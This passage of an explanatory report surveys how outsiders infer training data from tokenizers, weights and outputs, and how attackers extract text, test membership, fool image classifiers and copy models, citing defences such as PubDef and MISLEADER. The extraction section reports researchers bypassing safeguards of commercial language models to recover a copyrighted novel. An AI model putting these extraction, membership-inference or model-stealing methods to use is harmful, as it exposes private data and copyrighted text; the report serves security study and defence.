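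The amount of computation required limited who could attempt this work. For MetaCLIP, training a ViT-B/32 model took 64 graphics processors four days, and training a ViT-L/14 model took 128 of them a month. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments for OpenThoughts, and describe such exploration as prohibitively expensive for many researchers. But a rebuilder who accepts a slightly weaker model can use much less computation. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* reports 61.5% on ImageNet for a ViT-B/32 model trained on 33 million images. That is 1.9 points below the model trained on OpenAI's data, with about 1/12 of the images and 1/22 of the computation.

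## What does a model reveal about the data it was trained on?

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a training set from the model, even when the developer publishes nothing about the data. They can often work out the mix of languages from a small file that comes with the model, and they can sometimes get the model to reproduce long passages of its training text. They usually cannot tell whether the developer used a particular document, unless it appeared in the training data several times.

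### Tokenizers

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Developers often publish the tokenizer even when they keep the model closed, so that customers can estimate the cost of their queries.

Nearly all developers build tokenizers with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. It starts from single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, and merges that pair into a new token. It then counts again and repeats the process until the vocabulary is large enough. For example, it may merge "t" with "h", and later "th" with "e". The tokenizer has to apply the merges to new text in the same order, so the published file lists them in order, and readers can see which pair was the most common at each step. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, which suggests that the sample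 contained a lot of computer code.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used the order of merges to estimate the proportions of the text behind a tokenizer. They collect sample text for each category *i*, such as French or Python. To analyse a given merge, they apply all the earlier merges to the samples and count how often each pair *p* now occurs in category *i*, written *cᵢ*(*p*). Let *αᵢ* be the unknown share of category *i* in the tokenizer's data. If the tokenizer merged pair *m* next, then *m* must have been at least as common as every other pair *p*:

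Σ *αᵢ* *cᵢ*(*m*) ≥ Σ *αᵢ* *cᵢ*(*p*)

Each merge adds many inequalities of this kind. The samples are not the real data, so usually no set of shares satisfies them all, and the method looks for the shares that violate them least.

The method was tested on tokenizers trained on known mixtures. With five languages, the typical error in a language's share was about 0.02 percentage points. With five kinds of source, such as books, code and web pages, it was about 1.3 points, because English books and English web pages share most of their vocabulary. Random guessing would be off by about 20 points in both cases. The method also needs samples similar to the training data. In a test with ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7 when the samples came from Wikipedia but the tokenizers were trained on general web pages.

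Hayase and colleagues then analysed commercial tokenizers. They estimated that GPT-2's tokenizer was trained on text that was 99.1% English, which fits OpenAI's description of WebText. They estimated that the training data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was 62.6% code, and that the share in languages other than English rose from 3.2% for GPT-3.5 to 39% for GPT-4o. Anthropic had disclosed very little about its early Claude models, but they estimated that the tokenizer the first two versions appear to have shared was trained on data that was 57.5% code. Anthropic did not publish the tokenizer for Claude 3, so the same analysis could not be done for that model.

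However, a tokenizer's training data can differ from the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for the first Llama model, while the estimate from its tokenizer was 23.1%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mixture. Developers also reuse each other's tokenizers. Most of Llama 3's merge list is copied from GPT-3.5's, so an outsider who analysed the whole list would mostly be studying OpenAI's data.

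The vocabulary of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, contains material that the official description of their training data doesn't mention. OpenAI describes the data as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, technology, coding and general knowledge. The models' tokenizer extends the one OpenAI built for GPT-4o, which GPT-5 also uses. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the roughly 1,600 Chinese tokens in that vocabulary that are longer than two characters. It classed 46.6% of them as spam or otherwise useless text, including 27.7% from online gambling and 13.2% from pornography. GPT-4's older vocabulary contained no such tokens.

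Zhang and colleagues also estimated how common some of this material was. Tokens that the algorithm creates later tend to be rarer, so the researchers measured the relationship between a token's position and its frequency in public corpora, and applied it to GPT-4o. They estimated that pages related to one adult performer made up about 0.5% of its Chinese training data, but they could not check this figure against OpenAI's records.

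The spam may not have reached the model in those proportions. GPT-4o could correctly repeat only 54% of the spam tokens, compared with 96% of ordinary Chinese ones. Zhang and colleagues think the spam was present in pretraining but absent from later stages of training. Another explanation is that OpenAI built the vocabulary from rougher text than it trained the model on. If so, these tokens would be better evidence of the tokenizer's data than of the model's.

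Tokenizers can also help show whether a developer used a particular dataset. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) tests for this by looking for distinctive tokens that the dataset would have contributed. These tests were generally more accurate for larger datasets, which have more influence on the tokenizer's merges. A single document is very unlikely to change any of them.

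### Weights

Open-weight developers often release two versions of a model, one from before fine-tuning and one from after it. The difference between them is the combined effect of the fine-tuning data. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used this difference to pick substitute data out of a public corpus. Their method, SELECT, has five steps:

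1. Collect a pool of public texts. If the model's task is to classify text, have the fine-tuned model label each one, since the true labels are unknown.
2. For each text *x*, calculate how one training step on it would change the model's weights. This change, *g*(*x*), comes from the gradient, which shows how the model's error responds to each weight. To save computation, SELECT uses only the model's last layer and compresses the result to 4,096 numbers.
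3. Compare that change with the one the developer made. If *θ₀* is the original weights and *θ₁* the fine-tuned weights, the score is the dot product *g*(*x*) · (*θ₁* − *θ₀*), which is high when both changes point in the same direction.
4. Repeat the comparison at several points on a straight line between *θ₀* and *θ₁*. These points stand in for the intermediate versions that the developer did not release.
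5. Build up the dataset one text at a time, choosing each new text by how well it combines with those already chosen.

The last step matters because the texts with the best individual scores tend to resemble each other. On AG News, a task of sorting news articles into four subjects, a model trained on the 1,000 top-scoring texts was right only 48% of the time, well below a model trained on 1,000 random texts.

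To test the method, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 texts, used SELECT to choose 1,000 substitutes, and trained the original model again on those. In the classification tests, the pool was made up of Wikipedia passages and included none of the real training data. The last row of the table uses perplexity, which the students also used to compare their replica with GPT-2. It measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better.

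| Test | Random texts | SELECT | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 subjects (accuracy) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia, 14 categories (accuracy) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB film reviews, 2 categories (accuracy) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| MSMARCO web pages (perplexity) | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Among the classification tests, SELECT did best on AG News. On the other two, it closed less than half of the gap between random and real data. The MSMARCO result comes from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. With a smaller Llama model, SELECT reached 2.61 and choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity reached 2.63, so comparing the weights added almost nothing in that case.

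As with the rebuilt image datasets, the texts SELECT chose were useful substitutes for the original data but did not closely resemble it. Morris and colleagues measured the distance in meaning between the chosen texts and the real training texts. On AG News, the distance was 1.11 for random texts and 1.07 for SELECT's, and it fell to about 0.69 when real texts replaced all the chosen ones.

An attacker still needs a rough idea of what the data was. When Morris and colleagues tried to replace AG News with film reviews, accuracy was between 36% and 55%, depending on the collection. With Wikipedia passages it was 79%. This gives some support for hiding the sources, although Wikipedia is an obvious first guess. If the real fine-tuning data is public, the attacker may do better. When the researchers mixed the real data into the pool in another test, the texts SELECT chose came closer to the original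 data as the real data's share of the pool rose.

*WARP* (2026) uses weights to estimate how much of a fine-tuning dataset belongs to each subject area, instead of finding substitutes for the dataset. It merges models to simulate the missing stages of training, then converts the resulting pattern into these proportions. Both methods deal with fine-tuning. Recovering a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens is a much larger problem, and the SELECT experiments, with 10,000 short texts, are little evidence that it would work.

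An attacker may be able to recover individual records from a model's weights if the training dataset is very small. In *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, Maciazek and Allison (2025) attacked image classifiers whose final layers had been retrained on 10 to 40 pictures. They trained many similar classifiers on pictures they knew, then trained another network to reconstruct a picture from a classifier's weights. They counted a reconstruction as a success if it was close enough to a real training picture, and as a false positive if it was equally close to a picture from an unrelated training set.

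At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack succeeded 22% to 43% of the time against classifiers trained on 10 pictures, depending on the kind of picture, and about 5% of the time against those trained on 40. The attacker had to know how the developer trained the classifier and the number and kind of pictures used. A hospital that adapts a public model to a few dozen scans of a rare disease would therefore have a good reason to avoid describing those scans in detail, and a stronger reason to withhold the weights.

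### Extracting training text

An attacker who can only query a model may still be able to recover text from its training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The most successful runs on the first *Harry Potter* novel recovered about 96% of the book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 continued the text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

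That novel was unusually easy to extract. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of the text. They used different settings for each model, so their results can't be used to rank the companies by overall risk. But the results show that a commercial model can contain nearly all of a book, and that safeguards do not reliably prevent the model from outputting it.

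A model that reproduces a text was not necessarily trained on it. A capable model can finish a common phrase by guessing, and it can repeat any text that a user pastes into the prompt. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that researchers must therefore run the same test on comparable text that the model cannot have seen. They did this with Wikipedia articles and OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data Ai2 has published. They gave the model 50 tokens from each article and checked whether it produced the tokens that followed exactly as written.

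| Length of continuation | Articles in the training data | False-positive level from newer articles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The model exactly matched short continuations of unseen articles about a quarter as often as those of training articles, so testing only training articles would have overstated how much it had memorised. For longer continuations, the rate on unseen articles was close to zero. Only a long exact match is therefore fairly strong evidence of memorisation.

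Cooper and colleagues also examined whole books with Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, so they could calculate the probability of each passage directly instead of waiting for the model to produce it. They compared each book with a newer one by the same author, published after Meta had collected its data, and counted a passage as memorised if it was more probable than anything in the newer book. They first removed passages quoted from older works, because the model could have seen those elsewhere.

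By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games* and just under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*. Much of this text would be impractical to extract. An attacker allowed 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to get only about 12% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Someone with the weights can therefore find evidence of training that someone limited to queries would probably miss. All four books were in Llama's training data, so failure to extract a passage also does not show that the developer left it out.

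Keeping a dataset secret more clearly helps prevent extraction than it helps prevent others from rebuilding the dataset. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, writes that in extraction attacks "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract". In its example, researchers supplied a single sentence from a *New York Times* article and then recovered more of the article piece by piece.

This principle mostly concerns knowledge of the text itself. If the text is public, an attacker can look up an article's opening sentence and try it without the developer confirming that the article was in the dataset. The attacker also gains little by extracting an article that anyone can read, though its publisher may gain evidence for a lawsuit. But if the text is private, an attacker who learns that a company fine-tuned a model on its customer emails, and who knows the standard greeting in those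 emails, has a good starting point that they would otherwise have to guess.

A model's outputs can also reveal the proportions of different kinds of data it was trained on. *LLMSurgeon* (2026) estimates the mix of subjects in a pretraining corpus from the text a model generates, allowing for the possibility that the model produces some subjects more or less often than it saw them. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes a similar method that also uses known relationships between a model's training mix and its performance. For smaller models, NIST describes "property inference" attacks, which estimate what fraction of the training records share some trait. A competitor or journalist could use one to learn, for instance, what share of a lender's training records came from one ethnic group, without identifying anyone in them.

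### Testing for a single document

Membership inference tests whether a document the attacker already has was in the training data, so unlike extraction, it doesn't require the model to reproduce the text. The simplest test uses the model's loss on the document (the logarithm of perplexity), which is low when the model predicts the document well. Training lowers the loss on the training documents, so an unusually low loss suggests that the document was among them.

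A low loss may also mean that the document is easy to predict. A standard software licence would score well whether or not the model had seen that copy. To correct for this, the attacker can measure the loss on a reference model that did not train on the document:

score = loss on the reference model − loss on the target model

A high score means the target predicts the document better than the reference does. The attacker chooses a threshold and classifies every document above it as a member of the training set. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Researchers often combine results across all thresholds into one number, the AUC, which is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

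For years, researchers lacked a good way to check these tests on large language models. Many treated documents from before a model's cut-off date as members and later documents as non-members. But later documents also mention new events, people and products, so a test could separate the two groups by topic and appear to detect membership. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Das and colleagues in which simple classifiers with no access to the model beat the published tests on several such datasets. When both groups come from the same distribution, most tests score close to chance.

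Cooper and colleagues also used newer articles as non-members in their Wikipedia comparison, so a difference in topics may explain part of the gap they found. This is less of a concern for exact 50-token matches, which are hard to produce from general knowledge of a topic.

Banaei and colleagues avoided the problem with an experiment on OLMo 2 1B. Ai2 had published the model's training data and the order of that data, so the researchers could repeat the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining almost exactly. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by type, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data. Ai2's original model was a nearly ideal reference because it had trained on the same data apart from the substitutions.

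The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the added document was new to the model and appeared only once.

| Reference model | AUC |
|---|---|
| None (best of several tests) | 0.566 |
| The published version from before this stage | 0.603 |
| A model trained on the same data in a different order | 0.745 |
| Ai2's model, identical apart from the substitutions | 0.767 |

Dataset information helps an attacker here. Anyone can download the earlier version of the model, but training a close reference requires the developer's sources, proportions and filters, as well as a lot of computing power. Banaei and colleagues note that an attacker working from a published description would probably do worse than the result in the third row, because that reference was trained on Ai2's exact data.

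Even the ideal reference did not make the test dependable for individual documents. With one threshold for all documents and a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 3.8% of members. What that means in practice depends on how many of the tested documents were really in the training set. Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 documents, of which 200 were members:

- The test catches 3.8% of the 200 members, or about 8 documents.
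- It wrongly flags 1% of the 99,800 non-members, or 998 documents.
- Of the 1,006 flagged documents, fewer than 1% were in the training set.

If half of the 100,000 had been members, the test would have flagged 1,900 members and 500 non-members, so 79% of those flagged would have been members. The same test gives more reliable answers when more of the candidates are members, so an attacker who already knows the sources can improve the results by choosing candidates that are more likely to be members. Developers who hide their sources make this choice harder, although with public data the attacker can often guess, for example, that most of Wikipedia is in the training set.

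Some documents are much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each type of document and the ideal reference, the test detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers from arXiv. The detection rate for arXiv papers rose with repetition, from 6% after one appearance to 41% after four and 79% after eight, though the last two figures each come from only about 100 pairs. Removing duplicates from a corpus therefore makes its documents harder to detect, as well as saving computation.

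Other studies also find that the signal is real but usually weak. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks, which requires training many reference models. On models with up to a billion parameters, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Much larger commercial models may behave differently, but few attackers could afford to train many reference models for them.

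Fine-tuning data may be more exposed, since developers often train on a small dataset several times. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports an attack on a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters that reached an AUC of 0.74 and identified 12.4% of the training records at a 1% false-positive rate. This is far from enough to prove that a particular person's record was included, but a cautious attacker could use it to draw up a short list of likely records.

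### Testing for a whole collection

A publisher or an archive usually wants to know whether a developer used its collection rather than a single article. This is much easier to determine, because small differences add up across documents. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the added document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. The researchers calculated that 13 pairs would detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They would need 14 pairs with a retrained reference and 87 with the earlier published version. Most of the effect remained after the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot, so the test does not require access to the base model.

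These numbers apply only if the publisher has comparable documents that the developer did not use. Without them, the test can produce false positives. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with a set of StackExchange posts, neither of which they had added to the training data. In more than 99.9% of trials, the test wrongly indicated that the model had been trained on the papers. The model had been trained on many other arXiv papers, which made it better at predicting arXiv papers in general. This improvement was larger than the extra improvement from training on a particular paper.

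A newspaper might solve this problem by comparing its published articles with unpublished ones that the same journalists wrote during the same period. A photographer or a novelist may have no suitable unpublished work. The test also requires token probabilities, which are available for open-weight models but may be withheld by commercial services.

Adding up the results of membership tests on single documents is a poor way to estimate how much of each type of text a corpus contains. *LLMSurgeon* points out that these tests often work better on some types, such as memorised code, than on others. Counting the flagged documents of each type would therefore overestimate the share of whichever type is easiest to detect.

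### Which level of dataset information is exposed?

The methods expose different parts of the four levels of dataset information: sources, version or collection date, proportions and filters, and individual records.

| Method | Access needed | What it can expose | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing the tokenizer | The tokenizer file | Proportions, and sometimes large sources | High for languages, lower for sources |
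| Comparing weights | Weights before and after fine-tuning | Proportions and similar public data | Moderate, and depends on choosing a suitable pool |
| Reconstructing images from weights | Weights, training method and type of data | Individual records | Useful only for very small datasets |
| Extracting text | Queries | Individual records, which may identify a source | High for long matches, but failure proves little |
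| Testing one document | Token probabilities and preferably a close reference | Individual records | Low, unless the document was repeated |
| Testing a collection | The same, plus comparable unused documents | Sources | High if the comparison is fair |

The collection date and the filtering rules are harder to infer. A model that can reproduce a news article must have trained on data collected after the article appeared, but this gives only the earliest possible date. Developers often disclose an approximate date anyway, as OpenAI did when it gave June 2024 as the knowledge cut-off for gpt-oss. Spam in a vocabulary suggests that a filter was weak or was applied later, but it does not reveal the rule. An attacker would learn little from any of these methods about exactly what planted text must look like to survive filtering.

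## Does hiding the dataset stop attackers from fooling or copying a model?

Hiding the dataset does not stop attackers from fooling or copying a model, but it can make both harder. Researchers have copied image classifiers by querying them with unrelated photographs or with images that another model generated. An attacker who wants to fool a model can search for its mistakes by querying it, or can prepare the attack on a public model trained on similar data. Secrecy helps most against an attacker who can neither query the model nor find such a public model. Most of the evidence comes from studies of image classifiers.

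### Why attacks transfer

Models that learn the same task from similar examples often make the same mistakes because they rely on similar features. If two models both use the texture of fur to tell cats from dogs, disrupting that texture in a way too slight for a person to notice may mislead both, even if they differ in design and size.

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples that fool the target, out of those that fool the surrogate. For example, if an attacker alters 1,000 photographs, 800 fool the surrogate, and 200 of those 800 also fool the target, the transfer rate is 25%.

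Transfer rates are hard to compare across papers because larger changes to an image transfer more easily, and papers set different limits on the size of the change. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers, 12 of which reported transfer. The limits in those 12 papers ranged from 0.01 to 0.9. The transparency experiments by Fenaux and colleagues used a limit of 8/255, which is about 0.03 on the same scale.

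### Fooling a model with less knowledge of its data

Attacks on undefended models are very effective when the surrogate was trained on the same dataset as the target, as the table shows. The error rates come from experiments by Fenaux and colleagues, and each row uses the kind of surrogate that worked best on average.

| Target models | Errors with no attack | Average over nine attacks | Most successful attack |
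|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 98.4% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 21.3% | 29.5% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 32.7% | 36.5% |

Against defended models, the average attack raised the error rate by only 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet, even though the attacker had the right dataset. The defences also caused models to make more mistakes when nobody was attacking them.

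Attackers do worse when their data differs from the target's. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) sorts 164 attacks on image classifiers by what the attacker knows, including how far the attacker's data overlaps with the target's. The researchers report that attacks with partial overlap do better than attacks with none, and they cite work in which removing the overlap greatly reduced success. But they found no published attack designed for someone with plenty of data that only partly matches the target's, which they consider the most realistic situation. It is therefore unclear how much a developer gains by forcing an attacker to use a similar dataset instead of the target's own.

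An attacker can also usually get relevant data even when the dataset is hidden. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, point out that anyone who knows a model's task also knows roughly what data it was trained on. If a model tells animal species apart, its training set contained pictures of those animals, and an attacker can collect similar ones. A developer who sells the model has to tell customers what it does, so its task is public.

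Some attacks use surrogates trained on data that didn't overlap with the target's. These surrogates still respond to general properties of images, and the attacker looks for changes that disrupt those properties rather than changes that produce a particular wrong label. Suya and colleagues found only one attack that succeeded without queries, relevant data or a pretrained model. It manipulated the frequencies in an image, meaning its coarse and fine patterns.

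An attacker who can query the target can fool it without any dataset. The Square Attack, for example, tries random changes to an image and keeps those that move the target's confidence scores in the right direction. In one comparison by Suya and colleagues, it fooled the target on every image, using 2,317 queries on average. When the attacker also had four surrogate models, it tried a transfer attack first and used the Square Attack only on the images where that failed. Success stayed at 100%, and the average fell to 117 queries.

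Good surrogates therefore cut the number of queries the attack needed by a factor of about 20, but did not make it more successful. If secrecy deprived an attacker of those surrogates, it would help much more when the developer also limited queries. The attack's success also depends heavily on what the target returns. Within 10,000 queries, the best attack given only the predicted label succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks using every confidence score almost always succeeded.

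### Shared parent models

An attacker can benefit from the target's training data without having it or knowing what it was, by downloading a public model trained on similar data. That model has already learned much of what a surrogate would learn from the target's data. Suya and colleagues therefore classify such attackers by the data used to train the downloaded model, even if the attackers hold no data themselves.

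The NCSC's warning about parent models describes a case that particularly favours the attacker. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, so the new model usually keeps many of the parent's features. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a public image model on private photographs of skin conditions. An attacker who has the parent can calculate which small changes to a photograph most disturb the parent's internal features. Many of these changes may also disturb the clinic's model, even though the parent never learned to name a skin condition. Several of the attacks that Suya and colleagues reviewed target internal features because their designers expect such attacks to transfer better than attacks on a model's final answers.

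The NCSC gives no figures for this risk but mentions it again as a drawback of pretrained models, which save developers a lot of money. Many companies that keep their own data private fine-tune these models, so the warning applies to them too.

For these companies, the parent model's name may be more useful to an attacker than a description of the fine-tuning data. The name may also be hard to hide, because relatively few public models are good enough to be popular parents. *PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang et al., 2023) cites a method for picking a good public surrogate with a limited number of queries to the target, so an attacker who uses it does not need the developer to name the parent.

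### Copying a model with unrelated images

An attacker who copies a classifier by querying it does not need labelled images, because the target supplies the labels. Researchers measure the copy's accuracy, which is how often it gives the right answer, or its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the target. The two can differ, since two models that are each right 90% of the time may agree on as few as 80% of images if they never get the same image wrong. A competitor mainly wants accuracy, while someone preparing a transfer attack benefits more from fidelity, because the copy has to share the target's mistakes.

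In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) showed that the images an attacker uses to query a model and copy it need not resemble the model's training data. They trained four target models and copied each one twice, once using the target's own training images as queries and once using 60,000 random photographs from ImageNet.

| Target's task | Classes also in ImageNet | Target's accuracy | Copy made with its own images | Copy made with ImageNet photographs |
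|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 15% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 66.5% |
| 5 stages of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 54.3% | 47.7% |

The last row is the most relevant to confidential data. ImageNet has no category for diabetic eye disease, yet the copy reached 82% of the target's accuracy. Photographs from OpenImages, another large collection, gave similar results on all four tasks. Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial image-analysis service reasonably well for about $30 in query fees.

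Knowing the training data still reduced the number of queries an attacker needed. Querying the bird model with its own training images, of which there were only about 6,000, produced a slightly better copy than querying it with 60,000 random photographs. But an attacker can also save queries without knowing which dataset was used. In another experiment, Orekondy and colleagues pooled 2.2 million images from several datasets, including the target's own training images, and used an algorithm that learned which kinds of image to send next from the target's outputs. For the bird model, 10,000 queries chosen this way worked as well as 60,000 random ones from the same pool. A developer who trained on a public dataset may therefore gain little from withholding its name, because an attacker can include many public datasets in the pool and use the target's outputs to find the useful ones.

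Orekondy and colleagues started both the targets and the copies from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which gave the copies an advantage beyond their query images, since they had already learned from some of the same data as their targets. A follow-up to *Knockoff Nets*, *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), found that the method worked well provided both models were pretrained, according to *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021). The follow-up also notes that the attack relies on the target returning a full set of probabilities. Oliynyk and colleagues complain that papers on copying often fail to report whether the copy was pretrained, which makes it hard to separate the effect of pretraining from that of the query images.

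Some unrelated images are much less useful than others for copying a model. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) used several kinds of query to copy a CIFAR-10 model that was 95.5% accurate.

| Queries | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small photographs of other objects from the same original collection | 93.5% |
| SVHN, photographs of house numbers | 66.6% |
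| MNIST, handwritten digits | 37.2% |
| Generated images, with no real data | About 88% |

Collections of house numbers or handwritten digits are narrow, so an attacker learns little from how a model that sorts animals and vehicles labels them. ImageNet covers many textures and shapes, which probably explains why it worked for Orekondy and colleagues even on eye scans. The difficulty of the task matters too. When Truong and colleagues copied a model that reads house numbers, even random inputs produced a copy that was more than 84% accurate.

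### Copying a model with no real data

The generated images in the last row came from a second model, called a generator, which the attacker trains alongside the copy. It turns random noise *z* into an image *x* = *G*(*z*), and the attacker sends *x* to both the target and the copy. If *vᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the scores that the target and the copy give to class *i*, their disagreement is

*L*(*x*) = Σ |*vᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

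The attacker trains the copy to reduce *L* and the generator to increase it. The generator learns to produce images that the copy still gets wrong, and the copy learns from those images. The images don't have to look like anything recognizable, because they only have to expose disagreements.

This method needs a very large number of queries. To train the generator, the attacker has to estimate how a small change in the image would affect the target's scores, which means making small changes and querying again. Truong and colleagues needed 20 million queries for the CIFAR-10 copy and 2 million for a house-number copy that reached 99% of its target's accuracy.

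Later methods need fewer queries. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 copy that reached 75% accuracy after about 2 million queries and then kept improving. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) cuts the number of queries much further by using images from a ready-made image generator. With 5,000 queries and only the predicted labels, its copies of two CIFAR-10 models were 79% and 82% accurate. Five earlier data-free methods reached 10% to 13% with the same number of queries, hardly better than guessing among ten classes.

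But the copy in that paper had already reached 80.6% before the researchers sent any queries, because they had pretrained it on generated pictures. Most of its ability came from the image generator, which had learned from real images. To pretrain a copy this way, an attacker would also need to know which ten classes the target recognises. Oliynyk and colleagues note that many attacks described as data-free rely on pretrained generators. The attacker doesn't need to collect data or know what the target was trained on, but the attack still relies heavily on data that somebody else collected.

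A model trained on CIFAR-10 is easy to copy by current standards, because any image generator can produce pictures of the dataset's ten everyday classes. A model that grades rare tumours would be harder to copy, because public generators were probably trained on few examples. Truong and colleagues suggest that for difficult tasks, assembling a good set of query images could cost nearly as much as training a model from scratch. This gives a company with rare private data some protection, mainly because it keeps the files themselves private.

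Research on copying models other than image classifiers, including language models, is less developed. Oliynyk and colleagues found 50 papers on the subject but considered them too scattered to support general conclusions about how to evaluate such attacks. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that data-free copying now extends beyond images.

Changing the deployed model can hinder copying more directly than hiding its data. *MISLEADER* (2025) replaces the original model with a group of models distilled from it and designed so that copies trained on their answers perform poorly. When the researchers attacked a CIFAR-10 model with the *Knockoff Nets* method, the copy was 85.4% accurate without a defence and 54.9% with *MISLEADER*. The best competing defence reduced the copy's accuracy to 59.2%.

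### What an attacker gains from knowing about a defence

Keeping other facts secret can make a measurable difference. Attackers did better when their surrogate matched the target in being defended or undefended, so Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to calculate how much a developer would lose by announcing which kind of model it had. The table shows the target's error rate on ImageNet under one of the attacks, VNI-FGSM. The attacker chooses the row and wants a high error rate, while the developer chooses the column and wants a low one.

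| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the developer has to announce its choice before the attacker chooses (a Stackelberg game), it should defend the model. The attacker then picks a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.4%.

If the developer can keep its choice of model secret, neither side sees the other's move before choosing, so this is a Nash game. The developer's best strategy is to choose at random, using an undefended model 21.5% of the time. The error rate is then about 36.1% whichever surrogate the attacker picks, which is 0.34 percentage points lower than without secrecy.

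Fenaux and colleagues repeated this calculation for nine attacks on two datasets. Announcing the choice left the developer worse off in 11 of the 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the developer lost nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet by announcing.

The researchers argue that this is a notable loss, given that the developer revealed only whether the model had a defence. More detailed disclosures might increase the loss. The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows the whole table and always makes the best choice. An attacker who always used undefended surrogates, as earlier benchmarks of transfer attacks did, would cause an error rate of 30.0% in the defended model instead of 36.4%. Against that attacker, secrecy would keep the error rate 6.4 points lower, provided an announcement would have prompted them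 to switch surrogates.

In this game, the developer keeps the defence secret rather than the dataset, and the defence is much easier to protect. The developer could safely publish the odds of 21.5%, because those odds leave the attacker with no better surrogate to choose. Only the version in use at a given moment has to stay secret, and because the developer can change it at any time, it is much more like Kerckhoffs's key than a dataset is.

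### A defence that assumes public models

A developer can train the target model to resist attacks made with surrogates, instead of trying to keep good surrogates from attackers. Sitawarin and colleagues designed a defence called PubDef for this purpose. They assume the attacker can download every public model for the same task but cannot see the target's weights, train their own surrogate or send many queries.

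The developer attacks a few public models, saves the altered images and trains the new model to classify both these and ordinary images correctly. The choice of public models matters more than their number. The researchers grouped the models by training method, such as standard training or training to withstand blurred and noisy images, and took one from each group. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the model trained on blurred and noisy images lowered accuracy under attack by 31.7 points. Using all 24 public models instead of four raised that accuracy by only about one point.

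PubDef was tested against 264 transfer attacks, which combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods. Under the strongest attack, it classified 62% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 36% for the best earlier defended model of the same design and none for an undefended model. Without an attack, PubDef was about 78% accurate, only 2 points below the undefended model, while the earlier defended model was 63% accurate.

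These results are from 2023, and newer attacks may do better. Public models for ImageNet typically learn from the same images as the target, so the results did not depend on hiding the dataset. But they did depend on keeping the weights secret, because an attacker who had the weights could reduce PubDef's accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 1,000 queries could reduce accuracy to 8.8%, although adding random noise to the inputs brought it back up to about 80%.

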